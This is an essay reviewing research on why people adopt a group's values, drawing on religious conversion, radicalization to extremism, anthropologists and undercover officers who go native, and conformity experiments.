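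The case studies show traces of this pattern. Greil and Rudy report that two-thirds of the members of the Church of the Sun, an occult group, had read a book on such subjects before they came across it. Many of the converts Lofland and Stark studied had also read widely. One couple studied reincarnation, the Dead Sea Scrolls, the Rosicrucians and yoga-style meditation before they found the Unification Church. But their reading had not given them a settled belief. "The more we searched the more questions seemed to come up," the husband recalled. Books seem to have made them receptive to unusual ideas, but they committed to one only after they met a group of believers.

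One would expect that pattern from the way researchers chose whom to study. Lofland and Stark began with a group and asked how its members had joined. They would never have noticed someone who read the same books, found a satisfying answer and lived by it at home. Nearly all the studies of conversion described above would have missed such a person, so they can't show how common solitary conversion is. Researchers would learn more by starting with readers, or with people who watch sermons online, and following them to see who comes to believe and who then looks for other believers.

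China's illegal house churches may have converted many people who had no prior ties to members. According to Everton, Carsten Vala and Kevin O'Brien found that these churches recruit a substantial number of members from outside their own networks. But Stark and another co-author report that 90 per cent of rural Chinese Christians first came across Christianity through acquaintances, relatives or neighbours. The two findings could both be true, since urban churches may recruit differently from rural ones. As with the Hare Krishnas, strangers who were recruited may still have made friends in the church before they came to believe.

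### What a friend brings

In the groups that sociologists have observed, friendship often comes before firm belief. This counts against one simple version of the understanding view, in which people work out what they believe and then look for others who agree. But a friend can influence a newcomer in several ways at once. According to Snow and Phillips, a bond with a member can fill in what a newcomer doesn't know about the movement, make the message more credible, and increase the pressure to consider it. These effects correspond almost exactly to understanding, trust and belonging.

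In Nichiren Shoshu, the same person gave new members friendship, explanations and an example to follow. This was their Junior Group Leader, usually the friend who had recruited them. The leader answered questions, visited newcomers at home to help with the chanting, coaxed them to meetings and introduced them to other members. The movement told leaders to build "a warm and close relationship" with the people they looked after, and warned that newcomers who lost touch with their leader were likely to fall away. When a newcomer did, nobody could tell whether they had missed the friendship, the explanations or the example of someone they trusted.

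The effects of social ties and beliefs are easier to distinguish when the two conflict. Lofland and Stark describe a newly married university student in his final year who had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee and begun to accept the doctrine. His wife tried to accept it too, but she seemed nervous and even ashamed at the group's gatherings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group, though he still thought the message was probably true.

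The evidence as he saw it favored staying, but he left because he was closer to his wife than to his new friends. His tie to her determined whether he belonged to the group, but not immediately what he believed. He kept believing for months after giving up the friends who shared his belief, and then he stopped. By then he had no one to please by believing, and no one like Miss Lee to answer his doubts.

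## Radicalization: whether extremists join for the ideas or the company

People who join violent movements risk prison or death, so one might expect them to be surer of their beliefs than people who move in with a religious group. Some researchers think they are, while others think that most recruits follow their friends and learn the ideology later. The two sides are often explaining different things, because starting to approve of violence and starting to take part in it are separate changes that may have different causes.

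### Opinion and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate changes in opinion from changes in action by picturing a pyramid for each. *Understanding political radicalization*, a summary by START, an American research consortium on terrorism, describes both pyramids. At the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about the cause. Above them are sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and finally a few who feel personally obliged to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists, to terrorists. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, but McCauley and Moskalenko don't assume that people climb the two together.

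McCauley writes in ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* that about 100,000 American Muslims believe suicide attacks on civilians in defence of Islam are often or sometimes justified, but the authorities see fewer than a thousand as security threats. Even if all the suspected threats turned violent, 99 per cent of those with the opinion would not have acted on it. McCauley adds that many people join militant groups without any earlier radical ideas, because they want status, comradeship, revenge or an escape from their problems.

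Neither pyramid quite measures value adoption. Someone who tells a pollster that bombings are justified but does nothing more resembles Lofland and Stark's verbal converts, whose sincere belief guided none of their choices. A person who drives the car for a friend's attack may believe in the cause or may only be unwilling to let the friend down. In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) suggests that drawing people away from violence may be easier without trying to change their opinions. That would make little sense if radical opinions were the main thing keeping them violent.

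### Joining with friends

In his 2004 book *Understanding Terror Networks*, Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, made the best-known case that extremists join for the company. He gathered the available data on 172 jihadists and found that poverty, past mental illness, criminal records and brainwashing had little to do with their militancy, according to Penn Press' *Sageman's Deadly "Bunch of Guys"*. Most of them had joined in small groups of friends and relatives, each of which Sageman called a "bunch of guys", and the friendships had often begun before any of them took an interest in jihad. However, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Terror Networks* reports his view that the men chose violence for themselves.

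Sageman's figures, like those on recruitment to Nichiren Shoshu, cover only people who joined, and nearly everyone has friends. This is a version of the specificity problem, terrorism researchers' term for the fact that most proposed causes apply to far more people than ever turn violent. Dawson (2021), in *Bringing Religiosity Back In*, mentions that Sageman himself proposed it as a test of whether the field was making progress.

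Other movements provide better evidence about the order of events. Schuurman (2021) argues in *The Role of Beliefs in Motivating Involvement in Terrorism* that people more often adopt extremist views after joining an extremist movement than before. Many members of the Provisional IRA fully worked out their politics only in prison, where they had years to discuss them. Most members of the Red Army Faction, a German left-wing terrorist group, knew little about Marx and Lenin until they had time to read in prison. Neo-Nazi groups often attract people with music, excitement or a sense of belonging, and some of these recruits never take much interest in the ideology.

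These cases count against the idea that people join because they have understood a doctrine. What happens after they join is less clear. An IRA prisoner spent those years with comrades he depended on, but also in discussion and reflection. If he came out with firmer convictions, either the company or the thinking could have been responsible.

Schuurman studied the Hofstadgroup, a Dutch jihadist network active from 2002 to 2005. Its several dozen participants came from broadly similar backgrounds, moved in similar circles and appeared similarly committed to jihadist ideas, but only a handful carried out or planned violence. So their shared friends and beliefs can't explain which of them acted.

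One psychological theory of why someone might be willing to die for a group combines identity fusion with sacred values. Identity fusion is a feeling of being one with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. Sacred values are those that people refuse to trade for money or comfort. The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues, who combined the two ideas, use the term "devoted actor" for someone who has both. The theory therefore gives both ideas and company a role, and experiments on sacred values provide more direct evidence about it than life histories do.

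The second theory comes from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who argues that people turn to extremism in a quest for significance. They want to matter because they have been humiliated, have lost something or see a chance of glory. They encounter a narrative that presents violence as a way to matter, and people they know treat it as true. Wanting to matter differs from needing close ties, since a man could satisfy it with a heroic death that separates him from everyone he loves. But he would still need others to see him as a hero, so the theory relies on social reward too.

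### Lessons and a promise of Paradise

The political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz found more of a role for persuasion in his fieldwork with al-Muhajiroun, a radical Islamist movement in Britain led by the preacher Omar Bakri Mohammed. In Wiktorowicz's account, recruitment begins with a "cognitive opening", when something shakes a person's existing beliefs and makes them willing to listen to alternatives. The movement tried to create such openings, and Bakri advised recruiters to find out what worried the person most. With someone from Bangladesh, for example, a recruiter might talk about terrorism there, then food prices, the shortage of doctors and the clogged courts, until the whole system of government seemed to be at fault. The recruiter could then offer a different system.

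People curious about the movement could attend its religious lessons without risk and learn most of what they wanted to know. Wiktorowicz therefore had to explain why anyone did more than attend. In a passage from his book quoted in Vridar's *Does growing dewy eyed at the mere mention of paradise* (2016), he says that the lessons changed what people thought was in their interest. They taught that the only way to reach Paradise was to follow the movement's strategy, which included dangerous activism. Anyone who came to believe this had a strong reason to accept the danger.

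This is close to what Kelman called internalization, since the students already wanted salvation and came to believe through the lessons that activism was the way to get it. It doesn't show that they acquired a new ultimate aim.

Unlike Sageman, Wiktorowicz could compare people who joined with people who didn't. According to Fair's review of his book, one of the most important differences was that the non-joiners had a firm grounding in their Muslim faith before their cognitive opening, and the joiners did not. MI5, the British security service, reportedly reached a similar conclusion in a classified study of several hundred violent extremists. People who know a religion well may be better at spotting bad arguments about it. But Dawson points out that they may also be older, or more involved in the social life of their communities, and either could protect them. Someone who has prayed at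 the same mosque for twenty years, for example, could lose friends there by joining an extremist group.

According to Fair, some members later left because they no longer considered Bakri a legitimate authority. This fits the trust view well, since a member who had stayed only for the company would have had less reason to care about the preacher's credentials. Others left after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when membership became socially and legally riskier. For them, the promise of Paradise apparently did not outweigh every earthly risk. Fair also reports that new cognitive openings could lead people out of the movement when its ideology had no answer to a new problem, which suggests that at least some members kept thinking about whether the ideology was true.

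Still, the lessons brought newcomers together with committed activists, much as Nichiren Shoshu's meetings did. Wiktorowicz showed that study came before commitment, but he couldn't show whether a student who heard the same lessons alone, on a recording, would also have committed.

### The reasons fighters give

Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent who talked to many members of extremist organizations, said in a 2019 interview that none of them had joined out of belief and that "the ideology came later". Lorne Dawson, a sociologist of religion, thinks terrorism researchers accept such conclusions too easily. Jihadists constantly say they act for religious reasons, and researchers tend to treat these statements as propaganda that hides a political or personal grievance.

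Dawson gives three reasons for taking terrorists' statements about their own motives seriously. First, researchers have few interviews with terrorists, and social scientists normally rely on what people say about their motives unless other evidence contradicts it. Second, a belief can move people to act whether or not it is true, so a researcher can't rule out a religious claim as the real motive just because he thinks it is false. Third, people act on their own view of their situation, however strange it seems to outsiders. Dawson cites Jytte Klausen's research on the Twitter accounts of foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq. Klausen expected mostly practical messages and chat with friends at home, but four out of five tweets from the war zone referred to jihadist doctrine.

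In the second part of his argument (Perspectives on Terrorism, 2021), Dawson examines the evidence that jihadists know little about Islam. One report on 1,175 foreign fighters concluded that most had limited familiarity with its tenets. But its authors had information about religion for only 262 of them, and their figure of fewer than 15 per cent with any formal religious education was based on 203. Their data also came from open sources such as news stories, whose writers may never have asked about religion. David Jones studied 25 Canadian converts involved in violent extremism and found that an average of more than three years passed between their conversion and their involvement, although converts are commonly assumed to become violent before they have learned much.

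Dawson and his colleague Amarnath Amarasingam also interviewed foreign fighters themselves. Half of the 20 had received some formal religious education as children. Nearly all described something like a conversion in their youth. They stressed that they had studied and practised their faith intensively before they became radical, so if they remembered correctly, the ideas came early.

Extremists may not have joined for the ideas they cite. Dawson (2022), in *Talking to Foreign Fighters*, argues that religion so pervaded the way foreign fighters interpreted their lives that it must have been a primary motive, but also calls their accounts "inherently problematic". Schuurman adds that people in extremist groups, like religious converts, may learn to describe their motives in the group's terms.

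Dawson doesn't think that doctrine explains everything. In the University of Waterloo's *Radicalization starts with teen identity crisis for some youth*, he describes most of the fighters as young people from comfortable homes on a "quest for significance". Jihadist writers gave them a simple purpose, telling them that God required them personally to fight for other Muslims. Dawson calls this literature "very persuasive" and can easily imagine it convincing an angry 18-year-old. He has read it himself and not joined the fighting, so seeing why an argument appeals to people is evidently not enough to make someone act on it.

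Sceptics often cite two British men who ordered *Islam for Dummies* and *The Koran for Dummies* before leaving to fight in Syria. Dawson and Schuurman disagree about much, but they agree that this proves very little. Schuurman compares the two men to soldiers in Western armies, who can be dedicated to defending democracy without knowing much about their country's constitution. He argues that how committed people are to a belief matters, not how much they know about it.

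This defence of belief as a motive is reasonable, but it is a problem for the view that people adopt values because they understand them. If people can risk their lives for a doctrine they barely know, then detailed understanding of it didn't win them over. A supporter of the view could reply that they understood the part that mattered to them. Someone may see clearly why it is good to protect people who are being bombed and know nothing of Islamic law. But millions of people see that and don't go to war, so seeing it can't alone explain why some people do.

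### What the pooled studies show

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, pooled 1,302 results from 127 studies to see which characteristics go with radicalization. They separated attitudes (support for political violence), intentions (willingness to take part in it) and violent behaviour. They measured each link with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one thing that is associated with variation in the other, so a correlation of .30 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation and one of .05 for a quarter of 1 per cent.

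These are some of the results that bear on ideas and company. A dash means that the review gives no pooled figure.

| Characteristic | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviant or radical friends | .17 | – | .30 |
| Few social contacts | .16 | – | – |
| Identification with one's group | .07 | .25 | – |
| Identity fusion | – | .52 | – |
| Quest for significance | .14 | .11 | – |
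| Importance of religion in daily life | .05 | – | – |
| Exposure to radical media | .26 | – | – |
| Online contact with extremists | – | – | .31 |
| Commitment to a cause | – | .43 | – |
| Radical attitudes | – | .48 | .30 |
| Criminal record | .29 | – | .35 |

The figures for friends give McCauley and Moskalenko only weak support. Friends seem to matter more for what people do than for what they think, but the .30 for actions comes from only four results. When Wolfowicz and colleagues left out one of them, it fell to .18, almost exactly the figure for attitudes.

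Identity fusion has the highest figure in the table, but it should be treated with some caution because it comes from three results covering 650 people and concerns what they said they would be willing to do for their group. People who feel at one with a group may simply be more willing to say they would fight for it. The correlations for the quest for significance and for having few social contacts are much lower. Having few social contacts is the closest measure here of an unmet need to belong.

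Religiosity was also a weak predictor. Its correlation with radical attitudes was not statistically significant overall, though it was .10 and significant in studies of Islamist extremism. Dawson could fairly object that this measure captures how much religion matters in someone's daily life, so a devout pacifist and a would-be martyr would get the same score. Commitment to a cause is closer to what he means, and it was a much stronger predictor, although it too predicted intentions and not violence. The review included no measure of how well people understood an ideology or whether they could see its appeal, so it barely tests the view that people adopt values because they understand them.

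Previous imprisonment was the strongest predictor of actual violence, at .63, although this rests on just two results. A criminal record also predicted violence better than radical friends or radical opinions did. Some people may therefore have been drawn to violence already, and the ideas and the company came later and gave them a cause to fight for. Among Sageman's jihadists, however, criminal records had little to do with militancy.

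Exposure to radical media accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes, while time spent online accounts for almost none (the correlation is .06). Because people can read or watch propaganda alone, the link with radical media might be the best available evidence that ideas matter. But persuasion can't explain all of it, since people who already sympathize with a movement are more likely to watch its videos. A later review of media influences by Wolfowicz (2022) included only 4 experiments, alongside 49 observational studies.

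Families combine teaching and company even more closely. Zych and Nasaescu (2022), in *Is radicalization a family issue?*, reviewed studies of 148,081 people and found that those with extremist relatives tended to be more radical, with an effect of .26 on a scale much like r. The effect was almost the same, .27, for people whose parents had taught them about their ethnic group. A boy with an extremist father may believe him, want to be like him, or just have heard extremist arguments more often than other boys.

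Nearly all of these figures come from studies that questioned people only once, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. In the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, 186 of the 206 samples were cross-sectional in this sense. If people with radical friends hold more radical views, it may be because friends persuade each other, because radicals seek out other radicals, or because something else, such as a prison term, gave them both their friends and their opinions. Accounting for other influences can change the results a great deal. The correlation between experiencing discrimination and having radical attitudes was .09 in simple comparisons, but .02 and no longer significant in analyses that accounted for other influences.

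Following people over time should help show whether the ideas or the company came first, but researchers did this with only nine samples. The gaps between measurements were short, and the researchers generally started too late to catch people before they had begun to radicalize. To settle the order, they would need to recruit several thousand teenagers and ask about their friends and opinions every few months over a long period. Even a study of that size might include nobody who becomes violent, since very few people ever do.

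### Acting alone and acting without a cause

Some people become violent without comrades. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, lived alone in a cabin in Montana and sent bombs that killed three people between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to bring down industrial society and had found much of his case against it in books, above all those of the French writer Jacques Ellul. No group welcomed or praised him. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take up extreme values only to belong. But Kaczynski recalled being delighted that Ellul was saying what he had already been thinking. Understanding Ellul may therefore have given him arguments for a hatred of modern life he already felt, rather than changing his values.

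The Hofstadgroup member who murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam in 2004 is a more ambiguous example. Schuurman describes him as almost entirely consumed by his beliefs, and as a clear case of someone who became interested in the ideology first. He was also the most isolated person in the group. Schuurman and John Horgan had earlier traced the murder to his time in prison and the death of his mother, both in 2001. He found both answers and company, and these events could have led him to look for either.

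Even an isolated extremist may act for social reward. The killer attacked van Gogh in a busy street, and Schuurman and Horgan thought he wanted to show the world that he was a "true" Muslim. He also modelled himself on famous jihadists. On Byrnes's account of approval, he could have enjoyed their imagined admiration without ever meeting them. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, similarly call for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks, because these beliefs can encourage or discourage violence. But we can credit any loner with an imagined audience, so this explanation needs independent evidence that he had one in mind. Such evidence exists for another member of the Hofstadgroup, who planned an attack partly because he wanted some of the hero-worship the killer was getting from other jihadists.

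At the other extreme are groups that offer company and status but hardly any political cause. In March 2025 the FBI warned of online networks whose members push children into harming themselves or others. It said members' motives varied, and that some took part for social status or a sense of belonging. American officials have used the phrase "nihilistic violent extremism" for people who want to bring society down but have no clear idea what should replace it. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, many who join for status are high on the action pyramid and low on the opinion pyramid.

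Such networks are strong evidence that people will do terrible things for the approval of a group, even one they know only online, but much weaker evidence that approval changes what people value. A boy who hurts someone to impress the others may come to admire cruelty, or he may stop as soon as nobody is watching.

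## Going native: fieldworkers and undercover officers

A boy who joins a violent online network may not care why the others admire cruelty, as long as they accept him. Anthropologists and undercover police officers, by contrast, spend time with a group to find out how its members think, and their employers expect them to return with their loyalties unchanged. If understanding a group's values tends to make people adopt them, many fieldworkers and officers should change. If belonging matters more, the ones who change should be those who grew close to the group and lost touch with their old lives.

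### Why anthropologists feared it

In *The Reality of Spirits*, the anthropologist Edith Turner (1997) recalls that going native once "doomed" a researcher academically. One reason was a worry about objectivity. *Is there a place for faith in anthropology?* (Willerslev and Suhr, 2018) quotes Meyer Fortes, who wrote in 1980 that theologians must believe but anthropologists must be agnostic to describe a religion objectively.

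In *Beyond Belief*, Howard reports an argument by Katherine Ewing, who did fieldwork among Muslims in Pakistan. Ewing suspects that the taboo against going native comes from a refusal to admit that the people under study might know something about the world that the researcher doesn't.

Whatever its cause, the taboo makes anthropologists' accounts harder to use, because a fieldworker who came to share her hosts' beliefs had good reason to keep quiet about it.

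### Drift among London's magicians

Tanya Luhrmann moved to London in 1983 to find out why educated, middle-class people in a modern city practised magic. To research *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), she joined several covens and magical groups as an initiate. She spent almost every night of fourteen months with magicians, according to the International Times review *Persuasions of the Witch’s Craft by Tania Lurhmann*.

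She called the change she observed interpretive drift, "the slow slide from one form of explanation to another" (quoted in Mayer and Gründer, 2010, *Coming Home or Drifting Away*). Newcomers come to believe in magic by practising it, which gives them experiences that magical ideas seem to explain, rather than by weighing up the case for it. Suppose a newcomer takes part in a ritual to find a friend a job, and a week later the friend gets talking to an employer on a train. A year earlier the newcomer would have called this luck. Now she has a theory that connects such events with the ritual and is looking out for them, so she notices more of them, and the theory seems less odd each time.

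Luhrmann felt some of this herself. In *magic*, she describes exercises she did for thirty minutes a day over nine months. She would look round a room, then close her eyes and rebuild it in her imagination, or imagine going for a walk with a companion. After about a year, her mental images seemed sharper and more solid. One morning, after reading late into the night about Arthurian Britain, she woke and saw six druids standing against the window. She didn't think they had physically been there, but she remembers them being as distinct as the notebook in which she recorded the experience.

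In *Tanya Luhrmann*, a filmed interview with the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane (2022), Luhrmann recalls a train journey on which she was trying hard to understand a magician's book from the inside. She began to feel as if an electric current were running through her. Then smoke came out of her bag, where a battery from one of her bicycle lights was melting. She still cannot explain why it melted.

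The company of other magicians made such experiences easier to have and to take seriously. In rituals, a leader told a story while everyone else pictured it, and other magicians had seen visions too. But Mayer and Gründer point out that Luhrmann gave more weight to the practice itself than to socialization. Their own interviews with 11 German magicians and 28 members of Germanic heathen groups give her some support. Most of the heathens said they had practised alone for a long time before discovering others on the same path. This is a better example of belief coming before company than most studies of conversion offer, although pagans also learn to describe themselves as "coming home" to a group.

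Luhrmann wrote in her book that she had never believed in magic. Some critics objected that if interpretive drift were real, it should have affected her too. Mayer and Gründer reply that she never called it inevitable. Yet Luhrmann also wrote that only a strong disincentive against asserting that rituals affect the material world kept her thinking of herself as an anthropologist rather than a witch.

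She was a doctoral student at Cambridge, and other anthropologists would probably have thought less of her for asserting that magic works. She was not citing evidence against it. Her ties outside the magical world may have helped keep her out of it, as outside ties seem to hold back some religious converts. But the risk to her reputation was only a reason not to say she believed in magic, so her later remarks, made when she no longer had a thesis to defend, are better evidence of what she thinks. In 2022 she told Macfarlane that she had "a pretty weak supernatural commitment", though she saw a lot of value in going to church.

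Interpretive drift is a change in what seems true to a person, and it does not have to change what they care about. Someone could come to believe that rituals work and use them to try to get the promotion she had always wanted.

### Thirty years between knowing and believing

Edith Turner took the step that Luhrmann didn't. In the 1950s she and her husband Victor, also an anthropologist, lived among the Ndembu of Zambia for two and a half years. They studied Ihamba, a ritual in which a doctor removes a dead hunter's tooth from a sick person's body. According to Howard, Victor saw it as skilled social psychology with a good deal of hocus-pocus. The couple joined in Ndembu rituals as fully as they knew how, but regarded the spirits as part of the Ndembu's world and not their own.

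Victor died in 1983. Two years later Edith went back, wanting to get closer to what the Ndembu experienced. At the climax of an Ihamba ritual she saw a large grey blob come out of a sick woman's back. "Then I knew the Africans were right," she writes. She later spent a year in an Iñupiat village in northern Alaska, where she agreed with her neighbours that a whale can change the weather. She defends going native as a way to learn things that no detached observer could, and accuses colleagues who treat spirits as metaphors of "intellectual imperialism".

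Turner had known about Ihamba for some thirty years before she believed in it, so knowing about it was evidently not enough. She may, as a defender of the understanding view could say, have had only predictive understanding in the 1950s and first seen the point of the ritual in 1985. But she also remembers delighting in dancing in the moonlight during a fertility ritual on her first visit, so she had appreciated something even then.

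Several other things had changed by 1985. She took part more fully and was more willing to accept what she saw. Her husband, whose explanation she had shared, had died. In Alaska, a hunter she was close to often accused her of not believing, and she protested that she did. By 1997 she was a field associate of the Foundation for Shamanic Studies, which published her essay, so she had sympathetic colleagues in America too.

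Edith Turner may simply have been unusually open to spirits. She accepted the Ndembu's spirits, then the Iñupiat's, and felt something like electricity from Spiritist healers in Brazil. If her belief had come only from her ties to one people, we would expect her to have been more selective about which spirits she accepted.

### Understanding from outside

Susan Harding, who studied Jerry Falwell's Baptist congregation in Virginia in the 1980s, had religious experiences during her fieldwork but did not convert. She recalls in *the ethnographic act* that God spoke to her, the devil got hold of her, and a craving for "something more" possessed her for weeks at a time. When this happened, she would think "Oh, that's what they mean", not "God is real".

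Harding's understanding was much more than predictive. She knew from the inside what it was like to feel called, yet she resembles Williams's observer, who grasps the point of a concept without living by it. She credits her training, arguing that fieldwork is a discipline much like prayer and that it taught her to listen to her own experiences as if she were eavesdropping on them. But her profession also rewarded her for staying outside. She mostly kept quiet about these experiences because she was afraid of losing her readers, and colleagues were already uneasy about the project.

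Other fieldworkers lived partly by their hosts' rules without accepting the beliefs behind them. According to Willerslev and Suhr, E. E. Evans-Pritchard let oracles guide his decisions while he lived among the Azande in central Africa, but still wrote that witches, as the Azande imagined them, "clearly cannot exist". Emma Cohen spent eighteen months studying spirit possession in Belém, Brazil, and once held the bowl while a possessed healer spat out what onlookers said were thirteen catfish bones from a woman's neck. Howard reports that Cohen later explained belief in spirits by the way human minds detect agents. Howard thinks her approach is oppressive and that she neglected the bones, and it is reasonable to ask how much of the ritual's appeal she had grasped.

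The clearest cases of people understanding others' values without adopting them predate anthropology. Harding draws on Christopher Herbert's history of the Protestant missionaries who went to the South Pacific in the early nineteenth century. The missionaries learned the languages almost from scratch, lived among the islanders for long periods and recorded their customs in minute detail. At times they admired the islanders' imagination and ingenuity, and they realized that anyone raised under the same influences might live the same way. They still condemned what they saw as depraved and helped to justify its destruction.

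The missionaries had come to convert people, and their churches expected it of them, so they are a poor test of what happens to someone with no strong commitments elsewhere. But their case shows that long and close study of a people's values is not enough by itself to make a person share them.

### Undercover officers

Police officers who infiltrate a group also have a mission and an employer, but they must hide both. From 1968, London's Special Demonstration Squad placed officers inside political groups. Pump Court Chambers' *Years of missed opportunities and intrusion of privacy* quotes a public inquiry's finding that almost all the officers reported extensive details of people's political views, personalities, relationships and family lives. They knew their targets well and kept informing on them, though an officer who had privately come to share a group's politics might have kept filing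 reports to protect his job.

These assignments can last for years, partly because trust takes longer to build in protest groups than in, say, a staged drugs purchase, according to HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Longer assignments give officers both more knowledge of a group and closer ties to its members, so if officers who stay longer adopt more of the group's values, either could be the cause. Even intimacy doesn't necessarily end an officer's work for the police. The Independent's *Half of all undercover police officers in UK are ‘off the books’* reports that Mark Kennedy had affairs with several of the environmental protesters he was spying on.

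Researchers have asked a few officers directly about sympathy for their targets. In long interviews with five former British officers, several said they felt guilt or shame about the people they had deceived. They felt it most towards those they saw as vulnerable, such as parents and drug users, and less towards the very violent. One man who had bought drugs undercover said that he could do the job only by understanding what drove the people around him. He came to sympathize with them, found himself at odds with his colleagues and stopped supporting drug prohibition.

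He is the closest of the five to a convert, but he did not take up drug dealers' values. He came to think that his work was hurting vulnerable people, and he presumably already thought that hurting them was wrong. In Kelman's terms this looks like internalization, and it fits the understanding view fairly well. However, he had an abusive partner at home and treated the undercover work as an escape, so he had less to return to than most officers.

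The larger studies mostly measured distress and disrupted lives. *Stress in Undercover Policing* (Farkas, 1986) surveyed 82 current and former undercover officers in Honolulu. The most common symptoms were anxiety, loneliness, excessive suspicion and trouble in relationships, and they persisted after the assignments ended. The main factors associated with these symptoms were major changes in marriages and other important relationships, and being unable to talk to others about the work. Such isolation should make people receptive to a new group, but Farkas did not measure whether it changed officers' values.

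In a second part of the study, Farkas expected the 68 former undercover officers who were still in the department to break its rules more often than officers who had never worked undercover, but they did not. This counts against the idea that the work commonly turns officers into criminals, although the 68 did not include officers who had changed so much that they left the force.

For *Vice Isn't Nice*, Pogrebin and Poole (1993) interviewed 40 current and former undercover officers from eleven agencies in the Denver area. Habits from the work often disrupted their family lives and friendships, and many found it awkward to go back on patrol. But these habits don't necessarily reflect a change in values, since an officer who is still evasive with his wife a month after an operation may dislike the habit as much as she does.

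An undercover officer's false identity can resurface even if the officer had no real targets to grow fond of. *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002) followed 48 federal officers through three weeks of training exercises. Some reported that their invented self reappeared off duty. This was more common among officers who had changed their appearance and those who scored high on a scale of dissociative experiences, such as feeling detached from oneself. Colleagues also noticed more slips into character among officers who had practised picturing their undercover self. Like Luhrmann's exercises, this suggests that repeated imagining can have after-effects of its own. But the officers had rehearsed a character, and an officer who acts like a drug dealer off duty may still disapprove of drug dealing.

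The best-known cases are more dramatic. The Mob Museum's *Jay Dobyns* describes an American agent who spent almost two years with the Hells Angels, became obsessed with keeping up his persona and turned his attention away from his wife and children. Dissent's *Undercover Shenanigans* cites the sociologist Gary Marx's example of a Californian officer who rode with the same club for a year and a half. Marx uses the case to show how the work can ruin a personality, but the officer was also responsible for many arrests. Some officers enjoy the betrayal. In CBS News' *Befriending bad guys and the allure of going undercover*, one says there is nothing like putting an arm around a "bad guy", learning all his secrets and locking him up.

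### Knowledge or ties

The fieldworkers and officers who changed did not obviously know more than those who didn't. Harding and the missionaries had detailed knowledge but did not change, and Turner's beliefs changed decades after she first studied the ritual. Social ties explain the difference somewhat better. Luhrmann and Harding each had a profession to return to, where colleagues would have disapproved of such a change, while the British drugs officer was drifting away from his colleagues. But this pattern comes from a handful of life stories, and a reader looking for differences in knowledge could probably find some too.

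Nobody has counted how many fieldworkers adopt their hosts' values. Some who adopt them completely may stop writing for other anthropologists, and others have reason to hide the change. Police records are little help in counting undercover officers who change in the same way, because the records are incomplete. When inspectors first examined undercover policing across England and Wales, they found 1,229 undercover officers, and The Independent reports that half were missing from the national database. Writers also prefer stories about officers who came to identify with a biker gang to stories about officers who finished a two-year assignment and returned to ordinary police work.

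Fieldworkers and undercover officers also choose their work. Someone who spends years with witches or Baptists may have been drawn to them beforehand, as Bob the wine lover was in Byrnes's desire-first example. An officer who volunteers to live under a false name may already have been restless at home.

A better test would compare fieldworkers who know a group equally well but differ in their ties to it. Researchers could recruit pairs of doctoral students to study the same religious community and randomly assign one of each pair to live there. The other would work from texts, recordings and formal interviews, and spend the evenings with old friends. After a year, researchers would test how well both students could predict members' judgments of unfamiliar cases and explain what members find good in their way of life. They would then use choices made in private to compare the values of students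 with similar scores, and repeat the comparison two years later.

If understanding changes values, the two groups of students should change about equally. If belonging does, the residents should change much more, especially those who rarely phone home. The trust view also predicts more change among residents, but only where living with the members gives them reason to trust the members' judgement.

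The hardest part would be finding students with matching scores. Ewing's Sufi hosts believed that nobody learns Sufism from outside, because it comes through a relationship with a master and true understanding requires first-hand experience. If they are right, the students who went home every evening would do well at predicting but badly at explaining what is good about the life. Ties would then change people partly by letting them see what the members see, and matching students for understanding would hide that effect.

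## Experiments that separate understanding from belonging

An experimenter can show one person a group's view without the reasons for it, and give another person the reasons with no group present. Ordinary life and fieldwork rarely separate the two. In experiments, though, the group is usually a few strangers, the session lasts about an hour, and people seldom build their lives around the question at issue. It therefore matters whether an experiment changed a belief about facts, an opinion on some issue, a behaviour, or a value that the person would still act on alone.

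### Answers given aloud

In Asch's line task, the rest of the group gives a wrong answer without offering reasons. Asch's 123 participants made errors on 36.8 per cent of the trials in which the group was wrong. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern and added questions about politics.

Each student sat in a row with five accomplices posing as students, and answered fifth. On six of the ten trials, the accomplices all named the same wrong line. Students went along with them 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if they earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer. Some of the unpaid students therefore probably saw the right answer and gave the wrong one anyway, although the money may also have made people look harder.

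The students then answered yes or no to five political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. On the trade union question, 72 per cent of students said yes when the accomplices said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the accomplices said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

A simple model makes this figure comparable with the one for lines. Suppose a share c of students always repeat the group's answer. The rest say what they think, and a share b of them favour the proposal. Then:

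- share saying yes after a group that says yes = c + (1 − c)b
- share saying yes after a group that says no = (1 − c)b

The difference equals c for any value of b. For trade unions, c is 0.72 − 0.29 = 0.43, and b is 0.29 / 0.57, or about 0.51. So about four students in ten followed the group, and the others split almost evenly on the question.

These students gave their political answers once, in front of the group, so the experiment can't show whether any of them changed their minds. They may also have rarely thought about the questions before. Franzen and Mader expected people with a strong need for approval to conform more on the line task, but scores on a questionnaire measuring that need did not predict conformity in the sample as a whole, and predicted it only slightly among women. The overall result is some evidence against the belonging view, though a ten-item questionnaire may measure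 the need poorly.

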